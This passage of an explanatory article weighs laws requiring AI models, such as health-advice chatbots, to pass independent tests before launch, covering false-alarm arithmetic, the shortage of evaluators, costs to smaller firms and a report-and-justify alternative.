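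Opponents can cite Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford and told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. A poor test could block a good model or lead to official approval of a bad one. Approving a bad model may be the greater danger, because patients could trust a chatbot more after it passed a test that never covered their problem.

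A law that required models to pass every test could block sound models by chance. Suppose evaluators run 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% risk of failing a sound model. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the law blocked only models that failed the same test twice, with new cases the second time, that chance would drop to about 5%. But if each test catches a real fault 80% of the time, a model with that fault would fail both only 64% of the time. The second test should therefore be larger than the first, which is possible if evaluators have prepared extra cases.

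A shortage of evaluators is harder to solve quickly. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Chinese and American companies launched or updated more than 25 models in September 2026. If each needed 20 business days of testing, about 25 teams would have to work full time to test for a single type of risk. Reuel notes that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. Medicine has an advantage because hospitals already employ people who can judge the models' answers, but training and paying them would still take time.

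A requirement could also entrench the largest companies, which can most easily handle the delay and paperwork. Separate rules in each state would add to the cost of compliance. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by covering only products with many users and accepting one test for several jurisdictions. They could also limit the rule to a particular use, such as health advice.

Lawmakers could also require companies to have their models tested without requiring the models to pass. An evaluator would report before launch, and a company that released the model despite a bad result would have to publish its reasons. Because evaluation methods are still new, this would suit them better than a fixed pass mark. It would also prevent companies from quietly ignoring warnings, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Experience with Local Law 144 suggests that such a rule would also need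 a regulator who checks whether the reports exist and a penalty large enough that companies would rather comply than pay it.
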